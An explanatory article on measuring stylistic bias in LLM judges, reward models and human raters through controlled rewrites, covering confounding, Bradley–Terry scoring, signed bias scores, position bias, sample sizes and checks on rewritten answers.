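# Controlled rewriting experiments that separate style from substance in evaluator judgments

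## The problem of telling style from substance in an evaluator's verdict

A controlled rewriting experiment tests what an evaluator responds to when judging an AI system's answer. The experimenter rewrites an answer to change only one property, such as its length or its use of bullet points, and checks whether the verdict changes. These experiments are useful because a verdict reflects both substance and style. Substance is what an answer claims and whether it is correct and complete. Style is how the answer presents that content, including its length, formatting, tone and vocabulary. The two can be hard to separate, since an answer is often longer because it contains more, so every study has to state exactly what it counts as substance.

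### The evaluators and their verdicts

An evaluator is any person or model that scores, accepts or compares answers. Human evaluators mostly compare answers. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards its rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Experts often give scores as well. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons of medical answers by more than 730 clinicians, who also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal work both by scoring it against a checklist and by picking the better of two documents.

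An LLM judge is a language model prompted with a question, one or more answers, and the criteria for judging them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes three forms its verdict can take: a score for one answer ("pointwise"), a choice between two answers, sometimes with a tie allowed ("pairwise"), or an ordering of a whole set ("listwise"). The same model can judge both essays and code because the criteria are in the prompt, but its verdicts may change with the wording of that prompt or the order of the answers.

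A reward model learns its criteria from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. It normally outputs a single number with no explanation. *RRC* (2026) describes a "generative" reward model that writes its judgement as text, so the distinction between reward models and LLM judges has become less clear.

The effect of an evaluator's stylistic bias depends on how its verdict is used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model's scores are used to train another model, which learns to produce whatever scores highly. LLM judges can fill the same role. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers training with both pointwise and pairwise judges, and found that pairwise judges made training take roughly six times as long. On a leaderboard, a preference for long answers moves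 models up or down. When a judge checks work, its bias may let a bad answer through. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) examines a judge that decides whether each step of a process can proceed as it runs. Arena also uses a judge to check work. In October 2026, it replaced its fixed rules for spotting AI agents' failed command-line calls with an LLM judge, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

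### One verdict, several explanations

Suppose someone asks what an £80 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. Answer A gives the right price in plain words, and reads in full: "£75. It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter." Answer B is more polished but wrong. It opens with a friendly line praising the question, puts "Final price: £80" in bold, walks through two numbered steps, and closes by explaining that an equal rise and cut cancel out.

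If an evaluator picks B, the reason may be its numbered steps, bold type, friendliness or extra length. But the evaluator may also believe that the two percentages cancel, in which case style may have played no part and the verdict is an honest mistake about substance. A vote for A is just as ambiguous, because the evaluator may have done the calculation or may simply like short answers.

Let *c* be the credit an evaluator gives for being correct and *s* the credit for polish. A is correct but unpolished, so it earns *c*, while B is polished but wrong, so it earns *s*. The verdict depends on which is larger. A thousand more verdicts on pairs of this type would give a better estimate of the gap between *c* and *s*, but no estimate of either one alone. A third answer, with A's correct sum in B's layout and tone, would help separate them. Comparing it with A isolates the credit for polish, and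 comparing it with B isolates the credit for correctness.

Real evaluators face pairs like this. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above correct ones that were short or ungrammatical. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, compare a model that gives accurate but terse answers with one that gives less accurate answers that are long, flowery and well formatted. Which model is better has no one-dimensional answer. Votes in the French government's public arena present the same problem, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes the influence of longer, more confident or emoji-laden answers as hard to separate from what users really prefer.

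### Why comparing averages fails

With plenty of scored answers to hand, the obvious thing to do is to split them into long and short and compare the average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method and write it as a difference in means:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

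Here *R* is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *w* is 1 if the answer has the property (here, being long) and 0 if not, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of answers with and without the property.

Suppose an evaluator ignores length entirely and gives 8 points to every correct answer and 4 to every wrong one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Correct (8 points each) | Wrong (4 points each) | Average score |
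|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long answers | 80 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 100 short answers | 40 | 60 | 5.6 |

The naive method yields a "length effect" of 1.6 points, but each column shows that the true effect is zero. A correct answer, for example, gets 8 whether it is long or short. The entire 1.6 arises because long answers are correct 40 percentage points more often and correctness is worth 4 points (0.4 × 4 = 1.6). Collecting more answers from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

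The opposite error can also occur, with the averages hiding a real length effect. If the evaluator adds one point for length, but long answers are correct 40% of the time and short ones 65%, both groups average 6.6.

Reber and colleagues produced this failure deliberately, in a setting where they had a fair idea of the true effect. They replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a program that scores how positive a text is, because length should hardly affect its scores. They then removed reviews from a collection of film reviews so that the remaining long ones were more and more often positive. The naive estimate of the length effect changed with the mix of reviews, although the classifier stayed the same. For the actual reward models they tested, naive estimates of the length effect were much larger than estimates based on rewritten answers, and they suggest that much of the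 apparent length bias in reward models may be an artefact of naive measurement.

More careful comparisons reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers within the same question and the same LLM judge, and controls for which model wrote each answer and its position in the order. In one of its datasets, a doubling of length was still associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. The controls rule out several obvious explanations, but the longer answers may have deserved their higher marks because they covered more of what a doctor would want covered.

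The clinicians' votes are similarly ambiguous. In a subset of about 5,200 comparisons with paired ratings, Elhassan and colleagues found that in 39% of votes the clinician had rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the rejected one. Most of those cases were ties on a five-point scale, and the chosen answer was strictly less accurate in only 2.1%. So accuracy as the clinicians rated it cannot have decided that 39% of votes, but some other matter of substance might have. The study also compared how well two groups of features predict the votes, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than chance. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, and "surface" features scored 0.588. But the surface group includes clinician-rated completeness, which most people would call substance. A model with all the features reached only 0.731, far below the sum of the two scores, which suggests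 that the groups largely account for the same votes. Elhassan and colleagues present these figures as descriptive rather than causal, which seems right.

### Confounders, mediators and counterfactuals

A confounder is something that influences both the style of an answer and the verdict on it, and so creates a misleading association between the two. In the invented table, the likely confounder is the model behind each answer, because a stronger model might write longer answers and also get more right. The person judging can also be a source of confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who write their own prompts. These experts tend to ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like detailed, technical answers. Pooling their votes with everyone else's makes jargon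 look more popular than it would be with the general public.

A mediator is something through which a cause acts. If a model wins votes partly because it writes long answers, then length is a mediator between the model and its wins. Adjusting for a confounder removes a false association, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of a real effect. Which variable plays which role depends on the question. If someone asks whether length sways voters, the model's identity is a confounder to adjust for. If they ask how much voters like the model, length is a mediator, and whether to adjust for it depends on what the ranking is for, which data can't settle.

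A counterfactual is the thing that would have happened had one fact been different: here, the verdict the same evaluator would have given on the same answer with one property changed. The average gap between the two verdicts is the treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

*Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are two versions of one answer that differ only in whether they have the property. The treatment effect compares the two versions of each answer, whereas the naive method, despite its similar formula, compares averages over two different sets of answers. Ordinary data almost never contain both versions, because the model wrote either the long one or the short one and somebody judged only that.

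### The Bradley–Terry model

When verdicts are choices rather than scores, researchers need some way to turn wins into numbers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *r* and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference in strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A competitor has a 50% chance of beating an opponent of equal strength, and about a 73% chance if its strength is higher by 1. On a leaderboard, the competitors are models, and fitting the formula to the votes is a logistic regression that estimates one strength per model.

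For a reward model, the competitors are single answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)) and so makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In both uses, anything that helps to win votes raises *r*, whether it is a correct sum or a bold heading, so *r* alone does not show how much of the score comes from style and how much from substance.

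### Changing the text or adjusting the data

One of two solutions is to rewrite the answer and show the evaluator both versions. This works if the rewrite changes only the chosen property, or if the experimenter can cancel out whatever else it changed. The property must also be able to change on its own, which is uncertain for length because the extra words have to say something. *Judging the Judges* (2026) addresses this with two edits, since either test alone would leave room for doubt. One edit expands an answer with filler, and the other cuts a complete answer short. An evaluator that simply favors length should pick the longer text both times. An evaluator that attends to quality should be indifferent to the padding or mark it down, and should still pick the complete answer over the truncated one.

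The other way is to leave the answers as they are and adjust the existing verdicts by regression. The analyst adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each recorded difference between the two answers, as Arena does for length and formatting in its "style control", and the fitted terms account for the influence of those differences. Arena also added terms for two other biases, which it found when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model contests. One favored the answer on the left, and the other favored models from the same company as the model in the earlier part of the conversation. Position is easier to adjust for than length, because the site records where each answer appeared and position is not part of the answer, whereas length is tied to content.

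Adjustment therefore needs stronger assumptions about the data. The main ones, according to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, are that there is no unrecorded confounder and that every combination of the relevant properties has some chance of occurring (called positivity, or overlap). The invented table satisfies the second condition because it contains 20 long wrong answers and 40 short correct ones, so an analyst can compare long answers with short ones within each column. If every long answer had been correct and every short one wrong, no regression could have separated the effect of length from that of correctness. The first condition is harder to meet. Comparing answers within columns requires someone to have marked each one right or wrong, and vote data rarely include these marks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation, and give the example of step-by-step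 explanations in reasoning questions, which may make an answer both longer and better.

The regression also needs the right functional form. A single weight for length is appropriate only if an extra hundred words has the same effect on every task, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal degree of concision differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing. The effect of a rewrite can also vary by task, and the average will hide this unless the experimenter reports the tasks separately. Rewriting does have a practical advantage over adjustment, because anyone can compare the two versions and look for changes that nobody asked for, while a table of votes doesn't show an unrecorded confounder.

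## Choosing what to vary, what to hold fixed and what to measure

The third answer to the coat question, which is both correct and polished, appears in two experiments. The first varies style while holding correctness fixed, and the second does the reverse. An evaluator meant to judge only correctness should ignore the change in style and respond to the change in correctness.

Only the first experiment measures stylistic bias, but running it alone is risky because an evaluator that called every pair a tie would pass. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave AI judges twelve tests. Eleven use edits that should not change the verdict, such as adding an emotional tone or a note that most people prefer one of the answers. The twelfth breaks the reasoning in the better answer, so a judge that keeps its verdict has missed the flaw. *Debiasing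 as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) also combines 400 pairs that differ only in citations with 150 pairs in which one answer is wrong.

### What counts as one change

Researchers have to decide what counts as substance before the results are in, because the answer depends on what the text is for. Zhao and colleagues point out that a source label is presentation if the evaluator has to judge the final answer, but part of the work if readers need to trace each claim. The same pair of texts can therefore test for bias in one study and for quality in another.

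A single named feature may also combine several changes. Adding a citation adds a source name, perhaps some quoted evidence, and some length. Zhao and colleagues therefore made six variants of their cited answers, including one with only the source, one with only the evidence, and one that just adds length. For a similar reason, Lukassen and colleagues, who tested notes giving an AI assistant an identity such as "refugee", added a neutral note ("software engineer") as a control. In the typed decision models they tested, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text, the identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one. Without the control, the effect of adding any note at all would have looked like prejudice.

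If the two answers differ in quality, it also matters which one gets the feature. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one answer in each pair, and the typed decision models mostly marked the cited answer down. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citations and fell to 41% when the better answer had them. An experimenter who had added citations only to worse answers would have concluded that citations make judges more accurate.

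### Adding a feature and removing it

The average treatment effect covers all the answers in a dataset, some of which already have the feature. Reber and colleagues also define an effect for each group separately. With *W* = 1 for answers that have the feature and *W* = 0 for those that lack it, the effect on the treated (ATT) and the effect on the untreated (ATU) are:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big]$$

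$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

Both subtract the score without the feature from the score with it. To estimate the ATT, the experimenter removes the feature from answers that have it, and to estimate the ATU, adds it to answers that don't. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ATE} = P(W=1)\,\text{ATT} + P(W=0)\,\text{ATU}$$

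Suppose 40 of 100 answers use numbered steps, and most of these are recipes and repair instructions. Turning the steps into a paragraph lowers their scores by 1.5 points on average, so the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is 1.5. The other 60 are mostly short facts and messages of sympathy. Numbering them lowers their scores by 0.5 points on average, so the effect on the untreated (ATU) is −0.5. The overall effect is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.3. This suggests a mild preference for numbered steps, but the preference is stronger in the first group and reversed in the second.

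Reber and colleagues report that the three effects can differ substantially, and suggest that reward models may be asymmetric because human preferences often are. The comparison seems loose, though. A person may mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, but a reward model that scores one text at a time has no information about which version came first. Any gap between its ATT and ATU must come from differences between the two groups of answers or from imperfect rewriting. Reber and colleagues rewrite each answer twice to address the second source.

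Which effect to estimate depends on the question. Someone who suspects that numbered steps explain a model's high scores needs the ATT on that model's answers. A developer deciding whether to add numbered steps to a model that never uses them needs the ATU.

### Scores, choices and acceptances

The apparent size of an effect can depend as much on the outcome measure as on the choice of answers. Suppose an evaluator scores answers out of 10 and adds 0.3 points to any answer with bold headings. The table shows what four experiments on this evaluator would find.

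| What the experimenter records | Apparent effect of bold headings |
|---|---|
| Numerical score | +0.3 points |
| Choice between two versions, no ties | The bold version wins every time |
| Choice, with a tie if the scores are within 0.5 | Every pair is a tie |
| Acceptance of answers scoring at least 7, when 4% of plain answers fall between 6.7 and 7 | Acceptance rises by 4 percentage points |

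A numerical score records the size of an effect, but a one-point difference can mean different things for different evaluators. One reward model's scores may range over 20 points and another's over a fraction of one, so Reber and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of the scores before comparing models. A capped scale also can't show any gain for answers already at the top. The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied this order and found that, for strongly biased judges, scores from one fixed order matched human scores less well than averages over several orders. Averaging over about three random orders gave most of the improvement.

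Choices are good at detecting small preferences but don't show how small they are. A perfectly consistent evaluator that slightly prefers bold type will choose it every time, as will one that strongly prefers it. Choices can also miss a shift in the evaluator's judgment that is too small to reverse the verdict. For four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts, about as often as its verdict flipped. These shifts would matter if someone used the probabilities as rewards in training.

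Acceptance is the natural outcome to measure when a judge decides whether work may proceed, but it changes only when a score crosses the threshold. In the table, 96% of the plain answers also gain 0.3 points, yet their verdicts stay the same. A change in the acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the evaluator has become more lenient or worse at telling good answers from bad. Signal-detection analysis can separate these two effects if the experiment includes both good and bad answers.

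### The signed bias score

For choices, a convenient summary is the signed bias score that *Judging the Judges* uses:

$$b = P(\text{prefers styled}) - P(\text{prefers plain})$$

The score runs from −1, when the plain version always wins, to +1, when the styled version always wins. Zhao and colleagues use the same difference to compare cited and uncited answers. A score of zero means the two versions win equally often, which could happen because every pair is a tie or because strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

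Because *b* is signed, random inconsistency affects it less than it affects a simple count of changed verdicts. Some judges give a different verdict when the same prompt is repeated, and a simple count includes all of those reversals. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition. The typical typed decision model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests by the raw count, but in only three after the subtraction.

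Ties should count as zero and stay in the total. If the styled version wins 3 pairs out of 100, the plain version wins 1 and the rest are ties, *b* is 0.02. Dropping the ties would raise it to 0.50 and make an almost indifferent evaluator look heavily biased. The tie rate is also worth reporting, because a split of 35 to 15 and a split of 30 to 10 with 10 ties both give 0.40.

An evaluator should call a tie when two versions have the same content, but Zhao and colleagues show that it may also call one when one answer is better. They built 100 pairs in which one answer left out or weakened a step in its supporting evidence, and both of their human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to put correctness first, it called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts on these pairs. The prompt suppressed the judge's preference for citations but also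 made it worse at detecting a real difference. Experiments that allow ties therefore need some pairs with a known gap in quality, to check that the evaluator still picks the better answer.

### Showing both orders

If the styled version always comes first, an evaluator that always picks the first answer gets a bias score of 1, even if style has no effect on its choices. Showing each pair in both orders brings its score to 0. *Judging the Judges* originally put every answer formatted in markdown (a simple code for headings, lists and bold type) first, and later added 50 mirrored pairs to remove the problem.

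Some recent judges show little position bias but others still show a lot, so it is safer to balance the order of the answers than to assume that it doesn't matter. The five LLM judges of 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, beyond chance, when the answers swapped places, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. But all eight typed decision models had a clear position bias, and the worst changed 24 in 100. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second slot. In the 908 comparisons where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second answer both times in 794 and the first both times in one.

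Testing a judge on two identical texts isn't enough to rule out position bias, because the judge can easily tell that they are the same. *Judging the Judges* found position bias of at most 0.04 on identical texts. But when the study showed GPT-4o ordinary pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 4% to 21%.

There are two common ways to combine the verdicts from the two orders. One is to average them, counting +1 for the styled version, −1 for the plain one and 0 for a tie. The other, stricter rule is to record a winner only if both orders agree, and a tie otherwise. Both methods give 0 if the verdict reverses completely. If the styled version wins in one order and ties in the other, averaging gives 0.5 and the stricter rule gives 0. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses the stricter rule and reports the order-sensitive pairs separately,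 since an average would hide them. The stricter rule suits tests on equal content, where a tie is the right answer. It can lower accuracy when one answer is better. On LLMBar, a benchmark that sets good answers against superficially attractive bad ones, it cut the accuracy of three of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

### How many pairs

Once each pair has a single outcome of +1, 0 or −1, the bias score is their average, and its standard error for *n* independent pairs is:

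$$\text{SE}(b) = \sqrt{\frac{P(\text{prefers styled}) + P(\text{prefers plain}) - b^2}{n}}$$

With 50 pairs, no ties and a 70/30 split, *b* is 0.40 and its standard error is √(0.84/50), or about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about 0.15 to 0.65. That is enough to show that a preference exists, but not whether it is slight or overwhelming. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. With 200 pairs and the same split, the standard error is about 0.065 and the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.53.

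Small effects need far more data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference δ:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \times \text{variance of one difference}}{\delta^2}$$

For the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.8. Detecting a bias score of 0.10 without ties requires 2.8² × 0.99 / 0.1², or about 780 pairs. *Judging the Judges* reports a score of 0.10 for GPT-4o's preference for markdown, but 50 pairs, each shown in both orders, are probably too few to distinguish that score from zero.

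These calculations require independent pairs, which are easy to overcount. Judging 50 pairs in two orders produces 100 verdicts, but treating those as 100 pairs would shrink the standard error from 0.13 to 0.09 even if the second order added no information. Several rewrites of one answer raise the same problem. Lukassen and colleagues made 1,193 prompts about emotional tone from only 150 questions, so they computed their intervals by resampling whole questions. Correcting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error in Miller's analysis of one reading test with many questions per passage. Asking the judge again about the same pair reduces the noise in its verdicts, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

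### Paired tests and several features

The experimenter should also analyse the scores in pairs, subtracting each plain version's score from that of its styled counterpart, which amounts to a paired *t*-test. If the two sets of scores have equal spread and a correlation of ρ, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated effect to 1 − ρ times its unpaired value. Two versions of one answer should score similarly, so the reduction can be large. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs give the same precision as two unrelated groups of 1,000 answers each.

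For yes-or-no outcomes such as acceptance, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the two conditions disagree. *Judging the Judges* applied it to two prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 on 400 comparisons. The more elaborate prompt corrected 69 verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong. The test ignored the other 308, where the prompts were both right or both wrong. A split of 69 to 23 is very unlikely by chance (*p* < 0.0001). In a style experiment, the test would compare the number of answers the evaluator accepts only in the styled version with the number it accepts only in the plain version.

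An experiment that tests ten features at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, even if no feature has any effect and the tests are independent. Holm's method controls this chance by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. It finds the largest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/10 and counts all effects up to that rank as significant. The 35-to-15 split has a *p*-value of about 0.007, which is convincing if only one feature was tested. Among ten features, it would fail Holm's threshold of 0.005 if it were the smallest *p*-value, but would pass Benjamini–Hochberg's threshold of 0.01 if it were the second smallest. With either method, the correction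 has to cover every feature tested, including those left out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for all comparisons by design.

A statistically significant effect may still be too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues therefore called a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval lay above 5 wrong reactions per 100 prompts, and called the result unclear if the interval included that threshold. Solar Decide, a typed decision model, had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight judges, but it was so inconsistent that seven of its twelve results were unclear.

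## Producing the rewritten answers and checking them

A script, a language model or a person can edit the original answer to make the second version, or a model can write a new answer in the required style. These methods differ in which properties they can change and how easy their mistakes are to find.

### Ways of making the second version

The simplest edits follow a fixed rule, such as deleting all Markdown symbols, which leaves the words unchanged. A program can confirm that the edit happened. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested reward models on reWordBench, a benchmark that includes many such edits. Some of its scripts put spaces around punctuation marks, repeat an empty phrase such as "and true is true", or rename the variables in code without changing what the code does.

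Fixed rules can still damage an answer's content. A script that deletes every asterisk removes bold type, but it also turns "5\*4\*3" into "543". Removing the numbers from a list leaves "repeat step 2" with nothing to refer to. Rules also can't make an answer warmer or less technical, because that requires choosing different words.

A language model can make those choices for thousands of answers, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever property it was supposed to change. It can also change too little. In one of their examples, a film reviewer says he kindly gave the worst movie "a 2 instead of a 1". GPT-4o's positive rewrite calls it the best movie but keeps the score of 2, so the review no longer makes sense.

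Human editors can avoid that sort of mistake, but they have to be paid. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit had to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. At 25 cents each, the edits come to about $3,200 before the cost of checking. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the goal.

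Human edits also vary. In 176 pairs of edits, both edits had the same original and the same goal, and most of these pairs differed by at most one star in overall rating. Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor problem, but one star is a lot in this dataset, where changing noise from negative to positive raised the rating by only 0.72 stars on average. A single edited pair is therefore weak evidence, much less reliable than an average over hundreds of pairs.

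### Why a fresh answer is not a true pair

If a model answers the same question twice, once with an instruction such as "answer formally", instead of editing its first answer, the two answers will differ in content as well as formality. Some of the content differences are random and average out over many questions. Others come from the instruction itself and remain however many answers are collected. A model told to be brief has to leave things out, and a model told to use numbered steps may describe a procedure where it would otherwise have explained a reason.

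Matching answers on their recorded properties doesn't solve the problem either. Abraham and colleagues replaced each human edit with a different review that a classifier had given the same four aspect labels, then used these matched reviews to predict how each edit would change a sentiment model's output. The matched reviews scored 0.61 on a measure of whether the predicted change had the right direction, where 0 is perfect and random guesses scored 1.00. That was better than most of the explanation methods in the study, but much worse than a true pair. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses both human edits and matched reviews as training data, and describes both as approximate counterfactuals.

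A developer who wants to know how adding "answer formally" to a system's instructions would affect its scores should generate fresh answers rather than rewrite existing ones, because any change in content is part of the effect.

### Writing the rewrite instruction

"Make this more formal" is too vague to be a good instruction. A usable one names the property, lists what must stay the same, and specifies the output, for example:

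> Rewrite the answer below in formal English. Change only vocabulary and sentence structure. Keep every claim, number, condition and expression of doubt. Do not add information or correct mistakes, even if the answer is wrong or incomplete. Keep the layout and the order of points, and stay within 10% of the original length. Return only the rewritten answer.

The ban on corrections matters because a model that fixes an error makes the formal version better in substance. Without the last line, a model may open with "Here is the rewritten text:", which the evaluator would read as part of the answer. Srivastava and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt explicitly forbids such openings. The instruction also shouldn't mention that an evaluator will score the result, since that encourages the model to improve the answer.

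Reber and colleagues recommend repeatedly generating rewrites, reading them, and clarifying the instruction. They also note that changing the instruction changes the property being tested. "More helpful" could mean many things, while "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification" makes helpfulness partly a matter of length. Studies should therefore publish the exact wording. It is also safer to refine the instruction on a separate set of answers before seeing any verdicts, because otherwise the experimenter may unintentionally keep adjusting it until the expected effect appears.

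### One answer and three rewrites

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a coat, and the experimenter wants formal versions of the reply.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | You can return the coat for a full refund within 30 days if the tags are still on. After that, the shop gives store credit. |
| Clean rewrite | Customers may return the coat for a full refund within 30 days, provided the tags remain attached. Thereafter, the shop issues store credit. |
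| Drops a qualification | Customers may return the coat within 30 days and receive a full refund. Thereafter, the shop issues store credit. |
| Adds a fact | Customers may return the coat for a full refund within 30 days, provided the tags remain attached. Thereafter, the shop issues store credit valid for one year. |

All three rewrites are formal and fluent, so a check on tone or grammar would pass them all. But if an evaluator gives a lower score to the version without the condition about tags, or a higher score to the version with the extra detail about store credit, the experiment will attribute the difference to formal language. The more often a rewriter makes one of these mistakes, the more the average effect shifts in that direction.

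### Inserting an error while keeping the style

The reverse contrast keeps the style fixed and makes a correct answer wrong. The short answer to the earlier question about the coat's price was "£75. It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter." Changing £75 to £80 would make the answer contradict itself, so an evaluator could reject it without reading the question. A better wrong version is "£80. It goes up to £100, then loses a fifth." Its length and layout are the same and its arithmetic is consistent, so an evaluator has to compare it with the question to find the mistake.

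A script can insert simple errors by swapping a number or a name, or by adding "not". Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, argues that the main advantage of such scripts is that their failures are easy to find. He ran a script that replaced the first number in 30 of 50 Turkish sentences and silently skipped the other 20. Comparing each sentence with the script's output sorted all 50 correctly, which was easy because a skipped edit leaves two identical strings. The comparison shows that a sentence has changed, but not that it is now false. Scripts also produce only the errors their authors thought of, and the results can look unnatural.

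Language models can write subtler errors, such as a plausible wrong cause or a misapplied rule, but a string comparison can't confirm that they did so properly. One compromise is to have the model replace a single named claim and mark the replacement. A program can then confirm that the rest of the text is unchanged, and a person has to check only one claim.

### Degrading one quality at a time

An evaluator should respond to more than correctness. Srivastava and colleagues vary several qualities, one at a time, to make training data for reward models. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in their main experiments) first lists five qualities that matter for a given question, then five features of an answer that raise or lower each quality. It then rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to weaken one quality, such as factual accuracy, and the rejected answer to strengthen one. The instructions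 specify a "significant but isolated" improvement and a matching degradation.

Changing only one quality of an answer is hard, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer. They therefore also show the reward model the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, so that it learns not to reward the difference in length for its own sake. One of their reward models reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 81.2% for a model trained only on the original data. This shows that the rewrites are useful for training, but not that each one changed a single quality. An experiment that used them to measure a judge's sensitivity to clarity would need to check their length first.

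### Checking that the target changed

The first check is whether the rewrite has the intended property. A program can count headings, bullets or words. For tone or jargon, raters or a classifier can label each version separately, without knowing which one is the rewrite. A rewrite that fails this check usually makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the evaluator is comparing two answers in much the same style.

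An edit can pass the label check even if it changes more of the text than intended. Two edits of one review in CEBaB read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first was meant to make the ambiance negative, and the second to leave it unmentioned. Both passed, because most labellers gave them the intended ambiance label. But the overall rating rose from one star in the first to five in the second, and hardly anyone would attribute that to removing a remark about ambiance.

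### Checking that the claims survived

The next check is whether the substance stayed the same, and the best method depends on the task. For a maths problem, a program can compare the final answers, though it will miss a faulty step that still leads to the right answer. For code, a program can run the same unit tests (small programs that check the output for known inputs) on both versions. These tests cover only the behaviour their authors anticipated and don't check any explanation around the code.

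Ordinary prose needs a claim-by-claim comparison, in which a person or a model lists the claims in each version and looks for a match in the other. The comparison has to run in both directions to catch both the condition about tags, which appears only in the original, and the detail about store credit, which appears only in the rewrite. The list of claims also has to include the condition, because a checker that summarises the original as "full refund within 30 days" will miss its removal.

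Srivastava and colleagues have a language model compare the two versions and return a single verdict, "Pass" or "Fail". To pass, a degraded answer must be noticeably worse in the chosen quality and unchanged in every other respect. A single verdict is convenient for training data, but an experimenter should record separately whether the chosen quality changed and whether everything else stayed the same, because failing to change the quality and losing a claim distort the results in different ways. Experimenters should also read the checking prompts carefully, since the published prompt for verifying improved answers still refers to "the degraded response".

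Published error rates for such checks are scarce. Ballı's result of 50 out of 50 applies only to string comparison, which can't judge meaning. Models might not do as well on prose, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes called a tie when one answer had weaker evidence. It was choosing the better answer rather than listing differences, so it may have noticed some of the omissions and thought them unimportant. A checker that did the same would let faulty rewrites through.

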